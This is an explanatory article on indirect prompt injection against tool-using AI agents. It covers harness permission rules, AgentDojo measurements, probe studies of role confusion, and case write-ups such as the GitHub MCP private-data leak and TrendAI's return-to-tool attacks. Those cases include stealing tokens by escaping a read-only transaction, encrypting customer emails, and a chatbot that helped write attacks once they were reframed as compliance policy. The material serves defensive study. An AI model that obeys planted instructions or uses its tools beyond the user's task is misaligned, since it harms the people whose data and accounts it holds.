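# Keeping retrieved text from deciding which tools an AI agent calls

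## How an agent reads, decides and acts

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. A tool is a software function, such as one that searches a shared drive, sends an email or makes a payment, and the model can request that it run. People use agents to answer mail, book travel, write code and pay bills. Nearly all of this work requires the agent to read text by other people, such as web pages, incoming emails, shared files and database rows. Anyone who can write such text can include an instruction to use one of the agent's tools, and agents sometimes comply even though their users didn't want them to. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection. Most of the damage comes when a tool runs, so it helps to know how a piece of text can lead to that.

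### One turn of the loop

The model only takes in text and produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around it that assembles its input, receives its tool requests and runs the requested tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process step by step for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's computer.

A turn begins when the user sends a request. The harness then builds a prompt that contains standing instructions, a list of available tools and a series of messages ending with the user's request. Each entry in the tool list has a name, a plain-language description and a format for its arguments, the values a tool call must supply. For example, the Codex entry for running commands has the name "shell", a short description, and arguments for the command, the folder to run it in and a time limit. Users can add tools to this list from outside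 servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools and their descriptions to agents. Each message has a role tag that shows where its text comes from.

The model then responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request that names a function and gives values for its arguments. At this point the call is only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The harness reads the call, runs the function, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. Any outside text that a tool call brings back is an observation.

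In Bolin's example, a user wants to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model requests a command that prints the file, and the harness runs it and adds the file's contents to the prompt, directly after the model's request. This cycle repeats until the model responds with a message instead of a tool call. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

Almost everything stays in the prompt from one step to the next. Bolin explains that each prompt is an exact prefix of the next one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. The history also carries over into later turns, and Codex condenses it only when the conversation grows very long. A sentence from a file that the agent read at its third step is therefore usually still in the input when the model chooses its thirtieth step. Anthropic's interface puts a tool's result inside a user message, in a block that marks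 it as a tool result.

A coding agent has to read a README to edit it sensibly, and what it reads should affect the edit, so letting retrieved text influence the agent is not a defect. But it also means that text from outside helps determine which function runs next or, as *CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) puts it, "external bytes influence control flow".

### What the harness checks

The model can only propose a call. The harness controls whether the call runs, and most harnesses check it first. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has three kinds of rule for this. An allow rule lets the agent use a tool without manual approval, an ask rule brings up a confirmation prompt, and a deny rule blocks the tool. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A broad deny rule on commands for Amazon's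 cloud service therefore blocks even a harmless listing command that a narrower allow rule permits. Developers can also add hooks, which are pieces of their own code that run before these rules. A hook can refuse a call, but a call it approves is still subject to the deny and ask rules.

These rules check the tool's name and the pattern of the call, not the text that led the model to propose it. If the user has allowed a command, it passes whether the model proposed it because of the user's request or because of a comment in a downloaded file. Delattre and colleagues similarly describe current permission gates as using heuristics to decide, before execution, whether a proposed call may run.

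Older forms of access control do not solve this problem either. Least privilege means giving a program only the powers its job requires, and OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorize one application to act for them in another. Both remain useful, but *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) points out that neither determines what authority a particular request in ordinary language justifies. For example, a valid credential for a mailbox covers every email the agent could send from it. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) separates the question of whether the agent can reach a service from the question of whether a particular call falls within the authority and scope of the task. Here, authorization means answering the second question without relying on the retrieved text.

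A person could supply that answer. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It also does not prescribe how users and agents interact, so builders decide how much an agent may do without asking. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) treats both this and the question of who may widen the agent's permissions as design decisions. It includes a corner case in which a model writes "already approved" into the description of its own call. A harness that accepted the phrase as evidence would let the model, and whatever text had influenced it, decide whether the call was approved.

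### Indirect prompt injection

Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection under that name in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), and the software developer Simon Willison credited them with the term that April. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was a user who typed text to override the developer's instructions. Greshake and colleagues observed that once an application retrieves outside material, an attacker without access to the application can place instructions in content that its model will later read. They compared processing untrusted text to running arbitrary code, since in both cases an outsider's input can decide what the system does.

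An attacker can publish the text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it to a person whose assistant reads the inbox. The text can be invisible to human readers of the page, or it can be a short instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

Greshake and colleagues tested the idea on tools by building a chat application on GPT-4 and other OpenAI models, with functions for searching, fetching web addresses, reading and sending email, reading an address book and storing notes. In one demonstration, an incoming email contained instructions, and the model followed them by looking up the user's contacts and forwarding the email to them, where other models might read it. The tools returned prepared content, and no real email was sent. Bing Chat, a live product at the time, had a filter that blocked certain prompts when a user typed them but not when they came from a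 web page. These demonstrations were qualitative, so they show that the attack was possible in 2023 but don't measure how often it worked.

### The confused deputy

The underlying difficulty is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Staff had given the compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, permission to write in its home directory so that it could record statistics there. This was a system directory that also held the company's billing records. Users who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and entered it. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which was valid, and opened the file. The compiler then wrote over the billing records.

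Each component had followed its rules. Hardy concludes that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who invoked it and its own permission to write in its home directory, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. He finds that the obvious patches fail. The compiler cannot refuse to write in other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. A special check for the billing file leaves other sensitive files exposed. This is the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate powers on behalf of someone who lacks them.

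*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), which proposes an authorization mechanism for agents, compares indirect prompt injection to the problem with Hardy's compiler. The agent has the user's access to mail and files, which the writer of a web page lacks. In one respect the agent's position seems worse than the compiler's. Hardy's programmers knew which part of the code wrote statistics and which wrote debugging output, so they knew which authority each part should use but had no way to express it. In an agent, the model produces every call by the same process from the same prompt, so no separate part of the code produces the calls that serve the user.

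### What the attacker can and cannot do

Most research on these attacks assumes the same kind of attacker, which *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* describes in detail. The attacker controls some of the text or data fields in one or more observations, and may write open requests, disguised instructions, conditional steps or particular argument values. The attacker cannot change the user's request, the tool definitions, the harness or the tools themselves. An attack succeeds only if an observation induces a side effect that the user did not authorize, such as a sent message or an altered file. A plan that the model never carries out does not count, and neither does a call that the harness refuses. The paper leaves aside users who tell their agent to carry out whatever a document contains, since they have delegated the decision to the document's author.

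The weakest assumption in this threat model is that attackers can't write tool definitions. With MCP, outside servers supply the tool descriptions, and Bolin notes that a server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. A hostile server could therefore put its own text in the definitions.

Retrieved text can also do harm without causing a forbidden tool call. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a provider controlled only the text about its own offering, which a personal agent read before making a recommendation. Compared with neutral text, injected text raised the share of cases in which simulated users chose that offering by averages of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three environments. The users were language models, so the figures may not apply to people. The agent stayed within its permissions throughout and the user made the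 final choice, so a check on tool permissions would not have blocked anything.

An example adapted from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* shows a tool call going wrong. A user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent searches the company's files, gets the report's identifier, opens the report and prepares an email. Someone with access to the report has added a request to send a copy to an outside address as well. The model now proposes two emails, which use the same tool and attach the same file and differ only in the recipient.

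A rule that allows email lets both through, and a rule that forbids it prevents the user's own task. Ignoring all retrieved text does not work either, because the identifier of the report came from a search result. The paper's distinction is between information that fills in a task the user has already authorized, such as the identifier, and information that enlarges the task, such as the additional recipient. It defines a violation as follows, where *c* is a tool with its arguments:

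Violation(*c*) = Execute(*c*) and not Permitted(*c*)

Whether a tool call is permitted depends on the user's request and the legitimate steps so far, not on whether an observation prompted it. But no one has written down which calls are permitted. The limits of the task have to be derived from the user's one-sentence request, which names Alice but perhaps not her address.

### How researchers score the attacks

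Many studies of the problem report results on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents that use tools on untrusted data. It simulates four settings, each with its own tools and stored data. A user task is a request, such as inviting a colleague to a Slack workspace using the email address on her website. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as getting the agent to send a phishing link to someone else. AgentDojo pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting, which gives 629 security cases in total.

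| Setting | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

Debenedetti and colleagues recorded a correct sequence of tool calls for each user task. Attacks can use this sequence to place injected text where the agent will read it, in places that an outsider could realistically control. After the run, fixed code checks the state of the simulated inbox, calendar or bank account, and for user tasks also the agent's answer. The designers chose not to use a language model for this check because an injection that fools the agent might also fool that model.

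AgentDojo reports three measures. Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Attack success rate is the share of security cases in which the attacker's goal is reached. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent still completes the user's task and the attack has no side effects.

In the quarterly report example, a run would count towards utility under attack if Alice receives the report and the stranger does not. If both receive it, the run is a successful attack and does not count towards utility, although the user got what she asked for. If the agent stops and sends nothing, the run counts towards neither measure. An agent that never did anything would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without the two utility figures.

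A low attack success rate can also mean that the model wasn't capable enough to carry out the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 were easier to attack, and they suggest that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked. One travel task required the agent to book an expensive hotel and also email out the user's personal information. This attack never succeeded in their tests on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The agent often did one of the two, but AgentDojo scores that as a failed attack.

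An attack's success also depends heavily on its wording. One version succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases when it addressed the model and the user in general terms, but in about 23% when it used a wrong name for either. Choosing the most effective of four wordings for each task raised success by 10% over the best single wording. An attack success rate therefore depends on the attacks tested as well as the agent, and a more persistent attacker may do better.

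## Why text that names a tool works as an instruction

The harness records where each part of the prompt came from, but the model receives that record only as more text. Software first converts the whole prompt, including tool descriptions and retrieved pages, into a single sequence of tokens (words or parts of words). Gupta and Tembey (2026) note in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that the same layers of the network then process all of it, so nothing in the architecture separates instructions from data, which leaves the role tags to do it.

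### What role tags do

According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), role tags began as a formatting trick. Early language models continued whatever text they received, so a model given one arithmetic question might respond with another. Users worked around this by writing the prompt like a script, with a speaker's name before each line. Developers later replaced the names with formal tags that software inserts and users can't control.

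Ye and colleagues consider five roles: system, user, tool, assistant and reasoning (the working that some models write out before they answer). Developers added roles as the need arose, and role tags now show the model whether to answer a stretch of text or continue it, and how much authority the text has. System text outranks user text, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as instructions.

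Nothing enforces this ranking when the model runs. A tag is a few tokens, and it changes the model's behaviour only as far as the model learned in training to treat tagged text differently. Developers train models to rank instructions by role, but this only partly works. An attacker usually can't forge the tag on a tool result, because the harness adds it. But the attacker writes everything inside the tag, and the model may also infer who is speaking from the wording.

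### From a request to a tool call

A model writes a tool call the way it writes prose, one token at a time, and the probability of each token depends on everything before it. To make models useful as agents, developers train them to turn a request in ordinary language into a suitable tool call. The model chooses from the tools described in its prompt. Debenedetti and colleagues report that these descriptions take up as many as 4,000 tokens in AgentDojo.

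Suppose a retrieved document asks the reader to email a file to a certain address. The prompt already describes a tool that sends email, and the document adds the file and the address. Apart from the role tag, this looks much like the situations in which the model learned to call the email tool. The model is therefore likely to call it unless the tag, or something suspicious about the request, makes that less likely.

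This explanation is an inference from how models work. The experiments below measure whether attacks succeed and what a model's internal state contains. They don't compare a model before and after training for tool use, or measure how much more likely a call becomes when the text names a tool. Training in following instructions also doesn't always have the same effect. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained to follow instructions. Its results suggest that the later training makes models less likely to comply with an attack.

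### Measuring which role the model assigns

Ye and colleagues tested whether the tag or the wording determines how a model represents the source of a text. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict which role tag surrounded a token. The probes made this prediction from the token's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for it.

Ye and colleagues trained the probe on 250 passages from the kind of general text that models learn from, none of it written as instructions. They put each passage inside each of the five tags, which gave about 1,250 sequences per model, and added filler text so that a passage's position would not reveal its role. Because the words were the same in all five versions, the probe could learn only what the tag did to the hidden states. Real conversations would not have worked as training data because text in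 user tags also sounds like a user, so the probe could have learned the style instead of the effect of the tag.

For a token *t* with hidden state *h*, the probe gives a probability for each role. Ye and colleagues call the probability of the user role "Userness":

Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*)

A Userness score near 100% means that the hidden state resembles those of text inside user tags. When researchers write that a model "perceives" text as the user's, they have measured this resemblance. "Toolness" and the other scores work the same way.

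Ye and colleagues first tried the probes on a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The user's messages averaged 74% Userness with the correct tags and 75% with every tag removed, so a probe that had learned only from tags responded to style when the tags were missing. When they then put the entire conversation inside user tags, the assistant's replies still scored 92% for the assistant role and 1% for the user role.

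Ye and colleagues ran the test closest to indirect prompt injection on four open models, using 200 conversations. They compared the users' messages in their correct tags with the same messages inside tool tags. If the tag determined the role, Userness would fall to about zero and Toolness would rise to about 100% in the tool tags.

| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in tool tags |
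|---|---:|---:|---:|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

The tag moved the scores in the right direction, but only a little. These figures come from the middle layers, but the wording also outweighed the tag in the other layers. Ye and colleagues conclude that, to the model, "sounding like a role is indistinguishable from being one," and call this role confusion.

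That claim is too strong for some of the paper's own data. The messages in the table were ordinary chat, and the whole prompt in this test was inside the tool tags. The paper also measured 100 attacks in which the command was hidden in a web page that an agent fetched. These commands averaged 51% Userness and 33% Toolness, so the probe did not clearly identify their source. Even so, text from a stranger's web page should not look more like the user's words than like a tool's output.

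### Does role confusion predict obedience?

Ye and colleagues tested whether Userness scores are related to what the agent does by varying how user-like a command appeared while keeping the command itself the same. The command told the agent to find a file of secret credentials in its workspace and upload it to an outside server. They wrote 212 framings for it: 73 stated in plain words where the text came from, 42 copied the chat formats of other models, 67 were small variations on such formats, and 30 were controls that suggested no role.

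For each of 1,000 attempts, Ye and colleagues picked a framing and one of ten Wikipedia articles at random and hid the framed command in the page. The agent, running on gpt-oss-20b, had a command-line tool, and its user had asked it to summarize the page. The researchers calculated Userness over only the words of the command, before the model responded, and then recorded whether the agent sent out the file.

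The attack's success rate rose almost steadily with Userness, from 2% in the lowest band to 70% in the highest. Only 24% of the framings attributed the command to the user, but they made up all of the top 5% by Userness. Stating that the text came from the user could be enough to shift the score.

Ye and colleagues checked whether user-labelled framings were simply better attacks, for reasons unrelated to the model's internal state. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted success from both Userness and the role the framing claimed. Among framings claiming the same role, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness still multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8 (coefficient 6.01).

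The five framings with the lowest Userness included one that presented the command as the contents of a tool call and others that labelled it as tool output. If Userness drives success, an attacker gains little by making text look like a call the model has already written, and more by making it sound like a user's request.

The paper reports a similar result for text that imitates a model's own reasoning. Attacks written in this style succeeded far more often than attacks that made the same argument in ordinary prose.

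All 1,000 attempts used one command and one model, gpt-oss-20b, which was unusually easy to attack. In a separate experiment, where the user's prompt warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, a plain injection succeeded in 26% of cases against gpt-oss-20b and in 0–2% against the other models. The climb from 2% to 70% shows a strong relationship in a susceptible model, but not how steep it would be in a model that usually ignores such text.

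### Does the model mistake the source, or obey anyway?

These attacks might also work because the model follows a planted instruction even when its internal state registers that the tool result contains one. A clearer signal of where text comes from should help a great deal if models mistake the source, but it may change little if they register the attack and still comply.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence for this second explanation in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They ran agents on AgentDojo using eight open models with between 2 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters. For each model, they trained linear probes to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection, regardless of what the agent did next.

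A probe's AUROC is the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. On attacks, tasks and agent instructions that were not in the probes' training data, the best probe for each model scored between 0.934 and 0.979. Probes on the base versions of two of the models scored 0.964 and 0.945, so the signal they detect doesn't depend on later safety training.

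Dong and colleagues then had another language model rewrite injections repeatedly until they succeeded. On these attacks, probes for two of the models scored 0.999 and 0.992. An agent could therefore carry out an attack that was clearly detectable in its hidden states. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap.

The gap was visible in the written reasoning of one model, Qwen3-8B. Gupta and Tembey cite Dong and colleagues' analysis of 634 steps at which the model had just read an injection and the probe had flagged it. In 47.0% of these steps, the reasoning explicitly identified the risk, but the model's next action did nothing to defend against it. In another 30.9%, the reasoning never mentioned the risk. The first group is hard to explain as a simple mistake about who was speaking, although a model could describe a request as risky and still treat it as the user's.

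However, a probe's high score does not show what it has detected. Injected text tends to contain commands, and a probe might respond to commands in general or to other features of the conversation. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) raises this concern about Dong and colleagues' method. The paper separates injections from harmless instructions meant for people, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop, because these are common in real emails and documents. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that probes can learn shortcuts from small training sets, and they found that the difference between training and test scores shrank as they added data.

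Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, compared several internal signals. They gave each of two open models 2,000 injections, inside documents that the model had to process for a user, and sorted the injections by whether the model visibly complied. The table gives AUROC scores for how well each signal distinguished each group from 1,000 harmless prompts.

| Signal | Qwen3.6, model complied | Qwen3.6, model did not | Gemma 4, model complied | Gemma 4, model did not |
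|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Attention shifts away from the user's task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Text resembles system text (role probe) | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Latest tool result contains an injection (exposure probe) | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Prompt contains an injection (final-token probe) | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attack-related concepts | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

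The role probe separated successful attacks from harmless text better than it separated failed ones, as one would expect from role confusion. The exposure probe, adapted from Dong and colleagues, did too, so the attacks that worked were not the ones it missed. This fits the idea that a model can register an injection and still obey it. The last two signals were stronger when attacks failed, so some kinds of recognition may go along with resistance. The comparison is a limited guide to agents because Gupta and Tembey judged written responses without tool calls, and their version of the role probe measured resemblance to system text instead of user text.

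All of these results are correlations. Wen and colleagues intervened directly in the networks of five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In their main experiment, a model played a customer service assistant that had to discuss only its company's products, and some queries tried to make it abandon that role. When the model complied with an attack, they replaced its hidden state at one layer with the average from runs where it had resisted, then let it continue.

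Classifiers could tell attacks from harmless queries at every layer, with at least 80% accuracy in the most closely studied model. Replacing the hidden state had little effect in the early layers, but in the final third of the network it turned compliance into resistance in 77–92% of cases. The attack was therefore detectable well before the layers where changing the hidden state changed the outcome.

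Most of these attacks came from the user, so the model had no tool tag to misread. The result was weaker for retrieved content. In 600 cases, the replacement stopped 43.3% of the successful attacks, but a random change of the same size did equally well. Wen and colleagues stopped 95.5% in a 60-case pilot by using a cleaner average from the direct attacks. In full agent runs, changing the state at a single token did not control what the agent did.

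### A dispute about cause

Owain Mogford, a professional AI security tester, wrote the most detailed reply to Ye and colleagues. He accepts their measurements but questions their explanation. He repeated the main experiments on a single consumer graphics card and got results in the same direction. He then asked whether Userness and its related scores measure something that causes the model to comply, or only predict when it will. The wording of an attack might raise the probe's score and separately make the model comply, in which case lowering the score would not stop the attack.

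To test whether the direction that the probe reads affects compliance, he left the text of the forged-reasoning attack unchanged and pushed the model's hidden states along that direction. Compliance hardly changed, which seemed to show that the direction doesn't affect it. He then ran a control, pushing along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attacks. This should have changed the outcome if anything could, but it only lowered the success rate from 75% to 62% in one condition and from 25% to 19% in the other. His method was too weak to settle the question, so he withdrew the claim.

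He next replaced the hidden states of the whole injected passage with those from a reworded version that the model usually refused. The attack success rate fell from 75% to 25%, but a random change of the same size had the same effect. Two observations still made him doubt that role confusion is the cause. About 95% of the internal difference between the original and reworded attacks lay outside the directions the probe measures, and the probe's score no longer predicted success among attacks written in the same style. He tested only one model on 16 harmful requests, so these results are hints at most.

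One of the paper's authors conceded part of the point in the comments. The probe directions measure the model's sense of role, the author wrote, but are not the internal variable that produces it. Early attempts to steer the model along them had looked promising but did not hold up. The causal claim rests instead on the 212 framings. The command was the same in all of them, and Userness was measured before the model responded, so compliance could not have caused the score. The author argued that any hidden third factor would have to track the real tags, respond to false claims about the speaker and make the model comply, and that such a factor would simply be the perceived role.

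This argument works only if a framing affects the agent solely through the role the model perceives, but framings may have other effects. For example, a copied chat header also separates the command from the surrounding article, which might make the command more noticeable. The regression partly addresses this, since Userness predicted success even between framings that claimed the same role, but those framings still differed in layout and punctuation.

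Both explanations can be true. A hidden state can carry many kinds of information at once, so it may represent a command in a web page as the user's words while also encoding that the page contains something planted. Current evidence suggests that misleading wording makes models more likely to obey, and that models often obey injections even when their hidden states encode the injection's presence. Measuring how much each explanation contributes would require using role probes and exposure probes on the same agent runs, with real tool calls. Ye and colleagues probed only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and leave larger models to future work. Their probes can find only patterns that a linear classifier can read.

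### What names add

Naming the model and the user correctly made an attack only slightly more successful in a 2024 test on GPT-4o by Debenedetti and colleagues. Their standard injection announced an important message and asked the agent to do the attacker's task before the user's. Adding both correct names raised its success from 45.8% to 47.7%, which would be about 12 more of AgentDojo's 629 cases. In the same test, a wrong name roughly halved an attack's success.

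A wrong name may lead the model to treat the message as someone else's, which would fit role confusion, but the experiment didn't examine the cause. The size of the drop in success also may not generalize. When *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) repeated the comparison, correct names raised success by 4.1% and wrong ones lowered it only slightly. An attacker who doesn't know the names can leave them out with little loss of success.

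There is much less evidence on the effect of naming the tool. AgentDojo has a "tool knowledge" attack, in which the attacker knows which tools the agent has and can spell out the calls to make. Comparing its success rate with that of the same request in general terms would show how much the exact names add. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports results for this attack, but they give the share of user tasks completed, which doesn't measure how often the attacker succeeded. The paper describes a case in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text had overwritten the payment details, so the agent could not finish the task even if it ignored the attacker.

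An earlier benchmark, *InjecAgent* (2024), measures more directly whether text leads to a tool call. It places the attacker's instruction in a tool result and, for attacks that do immediate harm, counts a success if the agent's next action runs the tool the attacker wanted. It also varies whether the instruction comes with a demand to ignore everything before it. This tests the effect of insistence but leaves open the effect of naming the tool.

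An attack doesn't need to name the exact tool. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded nearly half the time by wrapping ordinary requests in an urgent message, and the model already chooses tools for ordinary requests from its user. A name might still help when several tools could do the job or when the attacker needs a particular sequence of calls, but this is a guess. The attacker must supply any argument the model couldn't work out, such as the address where stolen data should be sent. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, every framing contained the same command with the upload address written out, so the results can't isolate the effect of these details.

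A clear request for an available tool isn't sufficient either. Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive, such as emailing out a security code. The model's output depends on what the call would do as well as on whether the model can write it.

### Where the text stands

Position affects how a model treats text, separately from wording. Ye and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b associates the system role with the beginning of the prompt. In a test on scrambled conversations without tags, the earliest text scored close to 100% for the system role, and the score fell steadily from there. A genuine system prompt, correctly tagged but placed 100 tokens into the sequence, scored only about 5%. Tool results arrive later than this in almost any agent's prompt, so an attacker who writes a web page can't easily use position to gain authority.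 But long developer instructions may lose some authority towards the end.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that injections worked best against GPT-4o when placed near the end of a tool's response, with an average success rate of up to 70%. This may be partly because the end of the latest result is close to the point where the model starts to write its next step.

How much of the text the attacker controls could also matter. In AgentDojo's Slack setting, where agents read web pages and post messages, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest the rate is high because the attacker controls a large share of what the tools return. When an attacker writes an entire web page, the model has little else to read, whereas a comment at the bottom of a shared report is only a small part of the text.

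## Published cases of tools used on the word of retrieved text

Most of the results so far come from simulated mailboxes and open models, but researchers have also made agents misuse their tools in widely used products. In 2023 Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could trigger ChatGPT plugins, the add-ons that connected the chatbot to other services. By 2026 there were real attacks. An outsider took cryptocurrency worth at least $150,000 by getting one bot to post a command that another bot obeyed. Someone also published an altered version of a coding tool, probably after stealing a credential through the project's own AI agent.

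### Private data in a public pull request

GitHub is a website where developers keep code in repositories, which can be public or private. Its official MCP server lets an agent read and change a user's repositories. Anyone with an account can open an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository, so strangers can write text that the owner's agent will read.

*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, 2025) demonstrated that an issue in a public GitHub repository could lead an agent to leak private data. The security company set up an account with a public repository for a Pacman game and several private ones containing personal information. It then posted an issue on the public repository that was written to manipulate an agent. The user asked Claude Desktop, Anthropic's desktop application, to look at that repository's open issues. After reading the planted issue, the agent, which ran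 on Claude 4 Opus, fetched data from the private repositories and put it in a pull request, a proposed change to the code, on the public repository. Anyone could then read the name of a private project, the user's salary and their plan to move to South America.

Every tool worked as its developers intended. The user's credentials gave access to both kinds of repository, and opening pull requests is a normal job for a coding agent. But the user had asked about one repository, and no check compared the agent's later calls with that request.

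Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, which could have stopped the attack. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching. It seems not to have measured this, since DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports it as something the researchers suspect.

According to Invariant Labs, GitHub can't fix the problem by changing the server, because the server only carries out the calls it receives from the agent. Invariant doesn't mention any change by GitHub or Anthropic. It recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs, and proposes a rule limiting each session to one repository. Software outside the model would enforce the rule by refusing any call that names a different repository from earlier calls.

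This rule would have stopped the demonstration when the agent first tried to read a private repository. It would also block a user's request to copy a fix from one repository to another, and it would not stop the agent from following instructions in an issue to damage the public repository itself. Invariant Labs develops the software that enforces the rule, so it has an interest in recommending the rule. Its report describes one successful run and gives no success rate.

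### Return-to-tool

In *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* (2026), Sean Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro's TrendAI unit, named this pattern return-to-tool. Park defines it as a type of indirect prompt injection in which the agent is led to "call its authorized tools against the principal it serves", meaning the person or organization it works for.

The name "return-to-tool" alludes to return-oriented programming, an older software attack in which the intruder chains together fragments of code that the program already contains, without bringing any new code. In return-to-tool, the agent's approved tools take the place of the fragments, and the injected text determines their order. Park uses "indirect prompt injection" for the way the text reaches the model and "return-to-tool" for what the agent then does. An injection that only distorts a summary would therefore not count as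 return-to-tool.

This is close to Hardy's confused deputy. Park mainly adds an explanation of why common security products miss it. A web firewall looks for hostile code in incoming traffic, but the attack arrives as an ordinary support ticket. A container isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, but the attack happens between the agent and its own tools. Database roles limit which tables the agent can use, but the attack uses only those tables. The logs show the agent's own account using approved tools.

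The last two points depend on how the builder configures the system. PostgreSQL, the database in two of the demonstrations below, can restrict access to individual rows as well as whole tables. Someone could also detect an attack by comparing the agent's logged calls with its job.

No customer lost any data in these demonstrations. TrendAI's *Pwning Agentic AI Part II* shows that the company built all three systems for testing, although Park introduces the demonstrations as "production scenarios".

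A support agent had standing instructions to read customers' tickets and reply in comments the customers could see. The database that held the tickets also had a table of login tokens and keys for other services, which the agent's account could read but customers could not. The agent reached the database through an MCP server that was supposed to be read-only.

The attacker's ticket resembled an internal procedure. After reading it, the agent called the database query tool twice, first to read every token and then to write them all into the ticket's comments, where the attacker could collect them.

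The read-only setting should have blocked the call that wrote the comment. The server opened a read-only transaction before each query, but it accepted several commands in a single query, so a query could close that transaction and open one that allowed writing. The monitoring software company Datadog disclosed the flaw in August 2025, a month after the server's reference version was deprecated. A packaged copy with more than 100,000 downloads remained on Docker Hub, a site for sharing ready-to-run software. TrendAI reported it to Docker on 28 January 2026. Docker confirmed the flaw two days later and then removed the copy.

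TrendAI argues that the flaw did little harm before agents, because no employee would type the necessary sequence of commands by accident. An agent that runs whatever query a ticket describes gives outsiders a way to reach the flaw. This seems right for the system in the demonstration. But TrendAI also says that the attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the system works, and its example doesn't support this. The ticket identified the table of tokens and included the trick for escaping read-only mode, so a real attacker would need to learn or guess both.

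Fixing the server would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the comments, but not from reading them. The agent did not need the token table to answer tickets, so its account should not have had access to it.

Another agent ran on a schedule, without supervision, to read the latest support ticket and assign it a priority. Its account could read and change the database. TrendAI submitted a ticket through the public form. In response, the agent turned on the database's built-in encryption functions and encrypted every customer's email address with a passphrase from the ticket. It then assigned the priority as usual. Customers could no longer log in by email or reset their passwords.

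TrendAI compares this to ransomware, except that the attacker installed no malicious program. The company could sometimes recover the passphrase from the database's log of changes. Managed database services typically archive this log for several days, but PostgreSQL on a company's own server doesn't archive it by default.

The first test used GPT-4o in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. TrendAI then reproduced the attack in Claude Code and in its own agent. It reports success with six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all released in 2025 or earlier. TrendAI needed seven versions of the ticket to get one that worked reliably. ChatGPT at first refused to help write them, but helped when the researchers described the request as a compliance policy. TrendAI doesn't say how often the final version succeeded with each model, so the results show only that the attack was possible.

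The attack was also harder to notice because the agent had standing instructions not to explain its database operations, so an operator would have seen only its final message about the ticket's priority. The most direct safeguard would have been to let the agent change only the priority field of a ticket.

**The passport check.** Banks have to verify their customers' identities, and some use AI to extract details from identity documents. In TrendAI's version of such a system, a customer uploaded an image of a passport and ordinary software converted it to text. An agent running in Claude Code copied the name, date of birth and other fields into a database, and the customer then checked the result on a web page.

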